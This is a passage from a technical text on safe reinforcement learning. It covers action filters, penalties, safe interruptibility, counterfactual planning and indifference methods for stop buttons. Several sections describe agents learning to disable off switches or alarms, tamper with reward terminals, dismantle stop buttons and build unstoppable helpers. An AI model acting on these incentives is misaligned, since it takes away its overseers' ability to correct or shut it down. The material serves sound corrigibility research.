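Unlike deletion, which requires a list of dangerous actions or a model from which to compute one, a penalty requires only a signal when a violation occurs. The agent then learns which actions lead to violations. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalties produced useful policies that met the constraints and did better than the constrained algorithm CPO. However, the agent has to experience violations to learn from them.

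Penalties can also reflect how serious an event is, with a small one for a scratched wall and a large one for an injured person, whereas a mask treats the two alike. They can apply to harmless near misses too. Suppose the short route crosses the wet floor on one delivery in 1,000 but passes within a metre of it on one in ten. A penalty of 50 for each near miss makes the long route better by 1. The robot can learn this in about 900 tries, and should cross the wet floor about once in that time rather than 100 times.

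The near-miss penalty also discourages safe behaviour. A third route worth 9 that always passed close to the wet floor but never touched it would score −41, so the robot would avoid it. Potential-based shaping can prevent this. The designer keeps the large penalty for crossings and gives the area around the wet floor a low potential, so that the robot loses reward as it approaches and gets it back as it moves away. The early loss of reward helps the robot to learn, and the safe route is still worth 9 by the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The gain may be modest, however. On a simulated humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, although their size mattered much less than that of ordinary shaping terms, which made them easier to tune.

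## Action filters between the agent and the world

Under a penalty, the robot can still cross the wet floor if the reward is high enough. An action filter takes that decision away from the policy, so the constraint can hold even while the agent is still learning and proposing bad actions. Whether the filter is part of the transition dynamics depends on what information it uses. What the agent learns also depends on whether the training data contain the proposed action or the executed one.

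### The combined transition function

The filter of Hunt and colleagues replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the calculation to any rule for choosing the replacement. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be 1 if the filter has verified that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\pi_r(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the filter picks $b$ as the replacement. As before, a safe action has its usual effect, and an unsafe one has the average effect of its possible replacements:

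$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \sum_b \pi_r(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expected reward $r(s,a)$ changes in the same way. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

In this formula the replacement doesn't depend on which unsafe action the agent proposed. Under action projection it does, because the filter executes the safe action closest to the proposal. Both methods fit a slightly more general form. If $F(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the filter executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$, then

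$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b F(b \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,b), \qquad r'(s,a) = \sum_b F(b \mid s,a)\, r(s,b)$$

Combining the filter with the original dynamics gives an ordinary transition function, because its probabilities depend only on the current state, the proposed action and the next state. Any algorithm for MDPs can therefore use it. The same is true of a filter with memory, such as one that locks a robot's wheels after its third bad proposal, if the designer adds the memory to the state.

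When a filter always sends the parcel robot the long way, proposing either route earns 6 in the combined MDP, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing the short one.

Mestres and colleagues cautioned that a filter alone doesn't provide a way to find the best policy under the constraint. For one kind of filter, solving the combined MDP does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a "perfect" filter as one that intervenes if and only if the proposed action would take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe. For a ban, these are the viable states. Such a filter executes only actions that the deletion algorithm would have kept, so no policy can earn more than the best policy after deletion. The filter also lets all of those actions through, so a policy that proposes the best of them earns just as much. The two constructions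 therefore have the same optimal reward.

Real filters are rarely perfect. The safety check of Krasowski and colleagues must never accept an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one that it fails to verify, and the agent then loses any reward that action would have brought. A filter can also accept an unsafe action if it checks only the next step. A mask built from the forbidden pairs alone has this flaw, and it lets the parcel robot into the loading bay.

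### Filters that depend on the policy

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a broader model, the modified-action MDP. It adds one component to an ordinary MDP, a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability of executing action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because this function takes the whole policy as input, where $F$ took a single proposed action, it can describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activations before letting the agent proceed. It also covers unintended changes, such as those caused by worn-out motors or by compressing a policy to fit on a small computer.

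A filter that depends only on the state and the proposed action is the special case

$$P_A(b \mid \pi, s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, F(b \mid s,a)$$

Even a simple filter can depend on the agent's policy, so the state and proposed action alone don't determine the transition probabilities. Suppose the filter rejects forbidden actions and makes the policy draw again until it draws a permitted one, which has the same effect as a mask that rescales the remaining probabilities. If the short route is forbidden and the robot's policy is split evenly between the short route and the long one, a short-route proposal always leads to the long route. If the policy is split between the short route and staying put, the same proposal leads to staying put. A designer can still write this filter into the dynamics by treating the full set of probabilities, $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, as the agent's action.

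Langlois and Everitt point out that a filter can be reinterpreted as a state transition only if it uses nothing about the policy except its choice in the current state. Suppose an inspector allows the short route only to robots whose policy would wait at the loading bay. Two robots at Start could both propose the short route and get different outcomes because their policies differ at the loading bay. No function of the state and action alone can reproduce that difference. The designer could treat the choice of a whole policy as a single action at the start of the run, but would then lose the step-by-step structure that makes the Bellman equation useful.

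### Which action the learner records

Even when a filter fits into the dynamics, the agent may not learn about the combined MDP. Take Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each transition, it moves the estimate toward what just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

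where $\alpha$ is the step size. If a filter has changed the action, the designer has to decide whether $a$ in this formula is the action that the agent proposed or the one that the filter executed.

Suppose a guard randomly stops half the robot's attempts to take the short route, and each stopped run ends with a reward of 0. A learner that records proposed actions includes those zeros in its estimate of the short route's value. A learner that records executed actions enters them under "stop", so they never affect its estimate of the short route.

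| Recorded action | Estimate for short route | Estimate for long route | Robot proposes | Average reward | Crossings per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 5 | 6 | Long route | 6 | 0 |
| Executed | 10 | 6 | Short route | 5 | 0.05 |

On these numbers, recording executed actions looks like a mistake. The robot earns less, does more harm and never learns from being stopped.

But suppose the robot can first switch off the guard's alarm, which reduces its reward by 1, so that nobody stops it. A robot that learns from its proposals finds that the short route is then worth $10 - 1 = 9$. It switches off the alarm and crosses the wet floor on one delivery in ten. A robot that learns from executed actions doesn't adapt to the guard. It already values the short route at 10 whether or not the alarm is on, so it has no reason to switch the alarm off.

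### Four learning objectives

Langlois and Everitt determine which policies several standard objectives lead to when the learner knows which actions were executed. These objectives all have the same solutions in an ordinary MDP, but their solutions can differ when a filter changes the agent's actions.

The most direct objective is to find the policy that earns the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies do this by testing many slightly different policies and moving toward those that score well. They don't use states or actions, so the filter affects them only through the score. The solution is optimal for the world with the filter in it (Proposition 1).

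Q-learning instead seeks a solution of the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

This equation doesn't contain $P_A$, so its solution is optimal for the world without the filter, even though all the training took place with the filter running (Proposition 2).

A third family, which includes the algorithm Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action under the current policy:

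$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

With a filter, "the next action" is ambiguous. In Virtual Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the policy would choose, and the solution is again unaffected by the filter (Proposition 3). In Empirical Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the filter executes, so the estimate is correct for executing $a$ now and leaving the filter in place afterwards (Proposition 4). But the agent still picks the action with the highest estimate as though that action were certain to be executed.

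| Objective | Example | Accounts for the filter at this step | Accounts for the filter at later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

The last two columns correspond to two ways an agent might work around a filter. It can shape its present choices so that the filter doesn't act, or steer toward states where the filter interferes less, for example by switching off an alarm. Langlois and Everitt call the first an adversarial policy incentive and the second an adversarial state incentive. They mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce examples that defeated a learned filter.

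Empirical Sarsa only partly accounts for the guard, which can lead to odd decisions. Suppose the penalty for switching off the guard's alarm rises from 1 to 4.5. At Start, the agent values the short route at 10 and proposes it. One step earlier, when it can still reach the alarm, it correctly predicts that proposing the short route with the alarm on will earn only 5 on average, whereas switching off the alarm first would earn $10 - 4.5 = 5.5$. So it switches off the alarm. A reward maximiser would leave the alarm on and take the long route, which earns 6.

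An experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the filter's effect on the current step. An agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a filter inverts its preferences by executing action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability the agent's policy assigns to $a$. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best action, so the filter almost never executed it, and their average reward was −0.46. The evolution strategy put about 65% of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55.

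The equations for Empirical Sarsa may have no solution. In the paper's counterexample, one action is worth 2, another is worth −2, and a third earns 1 and returns the agent to the same state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The filter swaps the third action for the second, but only if the policy chooses the third with certainty. If the policy chooses the third action with probability less than 1, that action is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should choose it with certainty. But then the filter swaps it, the third action is worth $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, and the agent should choose something else.

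### Convergence and exploration

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning on executed actions converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of the unfiltered MDP (Theorem 6). Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy gradually stops exploring (Theorem 7), and Empirical Sarsa converges whenever its equations have a solution (Theorem 8). All three results apply to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action and shrink their step sizes suitably.

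The theorems also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible under a filter that enforces a ban. If the filter always blocks the short route, a learner that records executed actions never updates its estimate for that route, so the robot's behavior depends on the initial value. If all estimates start at 0, the robot soon settles on the long route. If they start at 20, a common way to encourage exploration, the estimate for the long route falls to 6 and the robot proposes the short route forever. The theorems therefore apply better to a supervisor who intervenes some of the time than to a hard constraint.

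### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved the result for Q-learning in the case of interruptions in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. If the robot treats these interventions as part of the task, they unintentionally strengthen its incentive to stay inside.

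Their remedy is to place the interruption in the agent instead of the environment. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy $\pi$ with a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving", so that the agent follows

$$\theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability of requesting an interruption in state $s$, and $\theta_t$ limits how often a requested interruption takes effect. $\theta_t$ rises toward 1 but stays below it, so the agent can still explore. This prevents any action from being blocked every time, but it lets some dangerous actions through during training.

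A policy is safely interruptible if its value, assuming no further interruptions, approaches that of the best uninterrupted policy, even though the agent learned from interrupted runs. The policy that earns the most reward under interruptions can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, with $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent can stay in the first state for 0.9 per step or move to a second state, where it can earn 1 per step. In the second state, an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the reward-maximising agent stays in the first state and is never interrupted.

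Q-learning passes the test if it explores enough, but Sarsa needs a simple modification to pass. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any change in the agent's actions, including changes that depend on the whole policy.

### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring a filter is good if the filter is a supervisor and bad if it is damage the agent could have avoided. Langlois and Everitt tested both cases in two small grid worlds adapted from work by Leike and colleagues.

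In Off-Switch, the agent has to walk to a goal through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the run. It can first detour to a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time, and most of the random moves lead away from the goal. A designer would want the agent to avoid both the button and the bottle.

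| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each algorithm got one case right and the other wrong, as the propositions predict. (Near the end of training, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability from a fixed learning rate.) Leike and colleagues had seen the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa. They suggested that it arose because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning, which rules out that explanation.

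An agent can get both cases right if the designer treats them differently. For the off switch, the learner should record the executed action, so the interruption doesn't count against the route. For the whisky, it should record the proposed action, so stumbling becomes part of the transition dynamics and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This again requires the change to the action to depend only on the policy's choice in the current state. In a third experiment, where the change depended on what the policy would do in a different state, the four algorithms learned three different policies.

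### Replacement, projection and masking compared

These experiments show what agents learn in the long run on small problems. Krasowski and colleagues measured how well neural networks learn with action masks, projection and action replacement. The replacement was either a random safe action or the output of a trusted backup controller.

They tested all three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with random disturbances. The methods used the same set of safe states. Five learning algorithms were each trained with ten random seeds. The agents never violated the constraint with any of the methods, during or after training. The table shows average rewards on the quadrotor after training for three of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better. "Penalty" means that the agent lost some reward whenever the filter changed its action. The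 replacement method used random safe actions.

| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Replacement with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Mask | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacement was the simplest method to build and did best in training on average across all five algorithms, but the ranking varied by algorithm. The mask came first with TD3 and last among the protected agents with continuous PPO, though many of the gaps for PPO are no larger than the variation between runs. The continuous mask was also a basic version that works only when the permitted actions form a box around the centre of the full range.

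Safety did not reduce task performance here. Without protection, TD3 and continuous PPO had violation rates of about 95% after training and earned far less reward. Discrete PPO learned to be safe without protection and performed about as well as the best protected agents.

On average, the penalty raised reward and reduced how often the filter intervened, but PPO got most of the benefit. With discrete actions and projection, interventions fell from 46% to 2% of steps, and with continuous actions and replacement, from 23% to 10%. For TD3 the penalty made almost no difference. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop proposing bad actions, which the combined MDP lacks. For the parcel robot, even a tiny penalty breaks the tie at 6 and makes the robot propose the long route, which matters if somebody later removes the filter.

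The same experiments also varied which action the learner recorded. When PPO with replacement recorded executed actions instead of proposed ones, the share of steps on which the filter intervened rose from 23% to 86% with continuous actions and from 2% to 82% with discrete ones. In the discrete case the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42. Krasowski and colleagues explain that PPO is on-policy, so it assumes that its data come from its current policy, and replaced actions don't. The result also fits the example of the guard, in which a learner that records only executed actions gets no negative feedback on its proposals. But the missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because TD3, which is off-policy, needed the filter slightly less often with executed actions (7% of steps instead of 12%). Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible,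 and using executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

They recommend projection only if the designer has already set up the necessary optimisation problem. Small numerical errors sometimes left that problem without a solution, so the system needed a backup anyway. Projection also puts the agent at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions may remain at the next step. A backup controller needs only one safe action per state, whereas a mask for discrete actions has to check every action.

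### Why projection makes learning harder

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* examines a further problem, which it calls action aliasing. The earlier robot can drive at 0 to 4 metres per second but is only permitted to drive at 0 to 2. Projection replaces a proposed speed $u$ with $\Phi(u) = \min(u, 2)$, so proposals of 3 and 4 both result in a speed of 2 and earn the same reward. If the best speed is 1, the agent cannot tell from the reward that 3 is closer to 1 than 4 is.

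How much this hurts depends on where the designer draws the line between agent and environment. If the filter is part of the policy, the learning algorithm computes how the return $J$ changes with the network's parameters $\theta$ by passing derivatives back through the projection:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{dJ}{d\Phi} \cdot \frac{d\Phi}{du} \cdot \frac{du}{d\theta}$$

Above the speed limit, $d\Phi/du = 0$, so the product is zero and the agent gets no signal to slow down. With several action dimensions, only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary disappears, so a robot over the speed limit can still learn to steer.

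If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm doesn't differentiate through it. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each proposal from experience. The true value is flat above the limit, but the critic only approximates it, and its estimate may still rise as the proposed speed falls.

The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same in both designs, so the choice affects how easily the agent learns but not what it could achieve. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is a penalty proportional to the correction, $w\,|u - \Phi(u)|$. Above the speed limit, this gives the reward a slope of $-w$, so an action of 3 becomes better than an action of 4. The paper adapts this idea to filters inside the policy. With suitable remedies, putting the filter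 in the policy matched or beat putting it in the environment in a range of tasks. However, it takes more computing time, and the designer has to build the filter into the network, while a filter in the environment works with any learning algorithm unchanged.

### A planner inside the dynamics

A filter corrects single actions, but a designer can also give the agent a different set of actions, which a safe planner turns into movement. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that push a box to a goal among obstacles.

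The agent's action is a subgoal, a position for the robot to move towards. A trajectory optimiser then plans a smooth path that ends as close to the subgoal as possible while keeping a minimum distance from every obstacle. A third component drives the robot along the path for $k$ steps. In the new MDP, the transition function gives the robot's state after those $k$ steps, and the reward is the total collected on the way. The new MDP has no cost or limit for the agent to learn about, so Yang and colleagues could train it with SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

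They compared the method with algorithms for constrained MDPs on Safety Gym, with the permitted cost set to zero. The table gives the share of successful runs, followed by the average number of time steps per run on which the robot broke the constraint. The "2" tasks have more obstacles.

| Task | Safety-embedded MDP | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 84%, 0.00 | 77%, 5.04 | 8%, 1.39 |
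| CarPush1 | 88%, 0.00 | 83%, 14.44 | 11%, 3.64 |
| AntPush1 | 79%, 0.48 | 2%, 9.35 | 0%, 0.00 |
| PointPush2 | 57%, 0.00 | 40%, 27.40 | 2%, 4.73 |
| CarPush2 | 58%, 0.25 | 38%, 41.58 | 0%, 7.28 |

The comparison is uneven because only the new method has a planner that receives estimated obstacle positions. The planner does seem to be what matters, though, since replacing it with a low-level agent that had learned to reach subgoals under a cost limit raised violations on PointPush1 from 0 to about 24 steps per run. With a real robot arm, the new method succeeded on 8 of 10 layouts and TRPO-Lagrangian on none, and neither broke the constraint.

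Because of the planner, the system takes 0.083 seconds per decision on average, about 500 times as long as the other methods, which only run a small network.

Moving the constraint into the dynamics also didn't make it absolute. The optimiser enforces the distance from obstacles with a Lagrange multiplier. Yang and colleagues kept this multiplier fixed during training to save time and encourage exploration, so the planner worked with a fixed penalty, and the robots hit obstacles. They adjusted the multiplier properly only in testing, which reduced the violations. The method also assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot can follow any smooth path. The robot's sensors are noisy too, and giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles raised the simplest robot's reward from 4.31 to 10. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in perception and modelling make safety hard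 to guarantee in practice, even with a safe planner.

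## Changing only the agent's model of what can happen

A robot that plans ahead needs a planning model, its own copy of the transition dynamics, to predict where each action leads. Editing only this model changes the robot's predictions but not the building. Such an edit cannot prevent a crossing, and it can hide the risk of one from the robot. It is useful, however, for making an agent ignore an event it should not try to influence, such as its own shutdown.

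### Two edits that hide the wet floor

Suppose the designer wants a model without crossings. One option is to redirect the bad outcome, so that whenever the short route would lead to the wet floor, the model puts the robot back at Start to try again. If $V$ is the value of always taking the short route, then

$$V = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1\,V, \qquad \text{so } V = 10$$

Another option is to delete the outcome and rescale the rest, as Scobee and Sastry did, which also makes the short route worth 10.

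In both models the short route looks harmless and better than the long one, so the robot always takes it. In the actual building, it still crosses the wet floor on one delivery in ten, because changing the model's probabilities does not prevent crossings. If the building had a gate that sent the robot back to Start before each crossing, the redirected model would be accurate and the ban would hold.

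Either edit also makes a penalty ineffective. With a penalty of 50 for each crossing, an accurate model gives the short route a value of 5, and the robot takes the long route. In the edited models the penalty never occurs, so the short route is worth 10 again. A designer who uses the penalty and adds either edit as an extra precaution therefore makes the robot more dangerous than it would be with the penalty alone.

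The results barely depend on how likely a crossing is. Even if the short route crossed the wet floor 99% of the time, both models would value it at 10. Discounting discourages the short route a little in the redirected model, because each return to Start delays the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot switches to the long route only when the chance of a crossing exceeds about 98.5%.

### Planning as inference

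A planner can also rescale the probabilities of outcomes without anyone intending it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews methods that treat planning as probabilistic inference. They give each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it was "optimal", and set the probability of "yes" to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this below 1. The methods then compute which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal. Under that condition, the probability of a run is proportional to its ordinary probability times $e^{\text{total reward}}$.

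This works well if every action has a single certain outcome. If outcomes are random, assuming success also distorts the dynamics:

$$P(s' \mid s,a,\text{optimal}) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

Bad outcomes become less likely than they really are, and an outcome with a value of minus infinity disappears, exactly as in the rescaled model. The value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

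As Levine points out, one very good outcome can dominate this sum even if terrible ones are likely, so the agent seeks risks.

For the parcel robot with a penalty of 50, a delivery without a crossing is worth 10 and one with a crossing is worth −40. The short route is then worth

$$\log\big(0.9\,e^{10} + 0.1\,e^{-40}\big) \approx 10 + \log 0.9 \approx 9.9$$

although its true average is 5. A larger penalty would make almost no difference, because the second term is already close to zero. The method picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so the robot takes the short route on about 98% of deliveries.

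Levine describes the planner as acting as if it could change the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how far it departs from the true ones. For the parcel robot, removing the crossing lowers the objective by $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.1, and avoids a penalty of 50. The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and infer only the policy. The formula then uses the ordinary average of $V(s')$, which brings the short route back to 5, and the robot takes it 27% of the time, as it did under entropy regularisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats the optimism as an artefact of exact inference. A designer who uses these methods should check whether the software holds the dynamics fixed.

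### An event the agent should ignore

Hiding the wet floor from the robot does harm because the robot should avoid it. A stop button is different because the designer wants the robot neither to prevent nor to cause a press.

Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10. During the delivery, somebody presses the button with probability 0.2, and a stop loses the whole reward. The robot can disable the button, which reduces its reward by 1, or save part of its work, which reduces its reward by 0.5 but limits the loss from a stop to 5.

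| Option | Value in the true model | Value if a press does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 |
| Save the work | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The robot disables the button when it plans with the true model, but carries on and leaves the button alone when it plans with a model in which a press has no effect. In the second case it also doesn't save its work, although giving up 0.5 reward for a 20% chance of rescuing 5 is worthwhile.

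One could try to solve this with a fixed reward $c$ for stopping when the button is pressed. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that the agent will give up reward to prevent a press if $c$ is too low, and to cause one if $c$ is too high. In the example, the robot disables the button if $c$ is below 5 and would rather have it pressed if $c$ is above 10. Values in between work only because disabling the button reduces the robot's reward by 1. Without that reduction, only $c = 10$ would remove both incentives, and 10 would be wrong if the next delivery were worth 12.

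### Counterfactual planning

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, edits the planning model instead. The paper is about hypothetical AI systems that match or exceed human abilities in general, but the construction applies to any agent that plans with a learned model. It separates the learning world, in which the agent acts, from the planning world, which exists only inside the agent's computer. At each step:

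1. The agent adds the latest state, action and next state to a record.
2. A learning system uses the record to estimate the transition probabilities.
3. The agent builds a planning world from these estimates, the current state and the reward function, and finds the best policy there.
4. It carries out that policy's next action in the learning world.

For the stop button, the learning world has an extra variable, the agent's mode, which is "go" or "stop". A press switches the mode to "stop", and from then on the agent only performs an action that does nothing. The planning world has no such variable. The agent may correctly predict that somebody will press the button, but in its plan it continues to act afterwards, so it gains nothing directly by preventing the press. (Q-learning on executed actions ignores interruptions in a similar way.)

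The learning system estimates only how the environment responds to actions, and the designer's code determines whether the agent can still act. The designer therefore doesn't have to search the learned model for whatever represents being switched off. This works only if the stop acts through the agent's choice of actions. If pressing the button instead cut power to the robot's motors, an accurate learning system would learn that the motors stop responding after a press, and the planning world would include the button's effect after all.

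Holtman adds two automatic stops. One ends the run after a set time, and the other stops the agent if its expected reward in the planning world exceeds a limit, which may mean that the agent has suddenly become much more powerful. The planning world includes neither stop, so the agent has no direct reason to evade them.

The same method can protect a terminal through which people send the agent improved reward functions. In Holtman's example, an agent can get a reward of 10 by making paperclips, or use that step to type in a new reward function that gives $10^{10000}$. A planner with an accurate model would choose the second option, even if it had only a small chance of working. In the edited planning world, the agent's current reward function applies to all future steps, whatever anyone types into the terminal, so an agent that tampers gives up the reward of 10 and gains nothing later.

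### Indifference methods

An older family of methods has the same aim but changes the reward. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. The AI could take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent to whether the detonation happens.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out several ways to do this. For an agent that has to change goals, they use a corrective reward. At the moment of the change, the agent receives

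$$C = V^*(R) - V(R')$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most it could still have expected under the old reward $R$, and $V(R')$ is what it now expects under the new one. They prove that the agent acts optimally for $R$ before the change and for $R'$ afterwards. If a press costs the parcel robot its whole delivery, it receives 10 as compensation. If it has saved work worth 5, it receives the other 5. All three options in the table then have the values in the right-hand column, although the robot knows exactly what the button does. Holtman finds the same correspondence for the input terminal: the edited planning world leads to exactly the same behaviour as an earlier design based on indifference methods.

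Another of their methods, effective disbelief, makes an agent behave as if an event $Z$ could never happen. The direct way is to delete $Z$ from the model and rescale. But if the agent can't affect the probability of $Z$, the designer can get the same behaviour from an accurate model by paying a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ happens. A policy $\pi$ is then worth

$$P(Z)\,c + \big(1 - P(Z)\big)\,V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$$

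where $V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$ is its value if $Z$ does not happen. Only this last factor depends on the policy, so the best policy is the same either way.

Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses 1 if it asks for identification or if a human inspector has to correct it, and it gains 1 for each drink it sells to a guest with a wristband. The inspector checks 1% of guests. The policy with the highest reward is to give everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.5 for judging age by appearance. If the robot plans as if the inspector checked every guest, it gives wristbands only to people it thinks are adults. The false model improves the robot's behaviour because it exaggerates the chance of being corrected, whereas the edits to the delivery example hid a danger.

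The equivalence fails for the wet floor because the robot's choice of route affects the chance of a crossing. With $c = -100$, the short route is worth $9 - 10 = -1$, so the robot takes the long one, but it takes the short route if the crossing is deleted from its model. The equivalence also fails for the stop button if the robot can disable the button, which is why that case needs the corrective reward.

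### What an indifferent agent neglects

The main objection is that indifference gives an agent no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues want an agent to repair its safety mechanisms, or at least report that they are broken, and to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, lists wanting to preserve the switch among the method's aims, but editing the planning model does not make the agent want this. If the stop button contained a battery worth 0.1 to the parcel robot, taking the button apart would raise the value of the delivery from 10 to 10.1, so the robot would do it.

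Holtman discusses the same problem with an agent that might turn its input terminal into paperclips. He proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and providing cheaper scrap metal nearby. This removes one motive for damage, but others can arise. For example, an agent might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and such threats work better if nobody can reach the stop button.

The designer could also penalise tampering. Holtman suggests placing alarm sensors around the agent's computer that trigger a penalty 200 times as large as the most the agent could gain. A tampering plan with even a 1% chance of setting off the alarm would then lose, on average, twice as much as it could gain. But this relies on the sensors and on the agent's estimate of the chance of an alarm. Soares and colleagues object to such penalties in general, because they give an agent a reason to look for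 forms of tampering that the penalty does not cover.

Corrective rewards have a similar weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest overcompensating the agent slightly to give it a small reason to keep the correction, and expect that this would probably not change the rest of its behaviour.

This approach can also fail when the agent builds a helper to earn more reward. The agent has no reason to give the helper a stop button, since a button has no use in the planning world. Holtman's limit on expected reward may stop the main agent before it finishes a powerful helper, but it does not stop a helper that is already running. He calls the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

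Poor preparation for real stops is easier to fix. Holtman suggests that a stopped agent could follow a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing. For example, the parcel robot could move out of a doorway. The routine starts only after the press, so it can't recover work that the robot should have saved earlier. The designer can reward that preparation directly. Suppose the robot earns 1 for saving its work, which is the expected benefit of saving in the true model. In the edited model, saving is then worth 10.5 and carrying on is worth 10, so the robot saves its work. It still has no reason to give up 1 unit of reward to disable the button. However, the designer has to think of each useful preparation in advance, because the robot will not discover any by planning.

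### Learning that undoes the edit

A robot that keeps learning may correct the mistake in its model. If the designer deletes the wet floor from the model only once and the robot keeps updating its estimates from experience, the robot will see a crossing on about one delivery in ten and move the probability back towards 0.1. This correction improves the model of the wet floor, but the same kind of correction restores the robot's motive to resist the stop button.

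Holtman replies that more accurate knowledge of the environment does not undo the edit, because the agent builds a new planning world at every step and always leaves out the mode variable. An agent that had learned the environment perfectly would predict every press and still plan as if it could act afterwards.

This depends on the learner attributing events to the right causes. After a press, the parcel robot always executes "stay" and always stands still. It may stand still because its action was "stay", or because a pressed button holds it in place whatever action it takes. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but under the second, the planning world contains a working stop button. Holtman requires the model to predict correctly for every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record, and expects random exploration and a preference for simple explanations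 to achieve this in most cases. Exploration can't distinguish these two explanations if a stopped robot never tries another action, so the learner must rely on the preference for simplicity and on what it learned about "stay" before the press.

### Thornley's theorems

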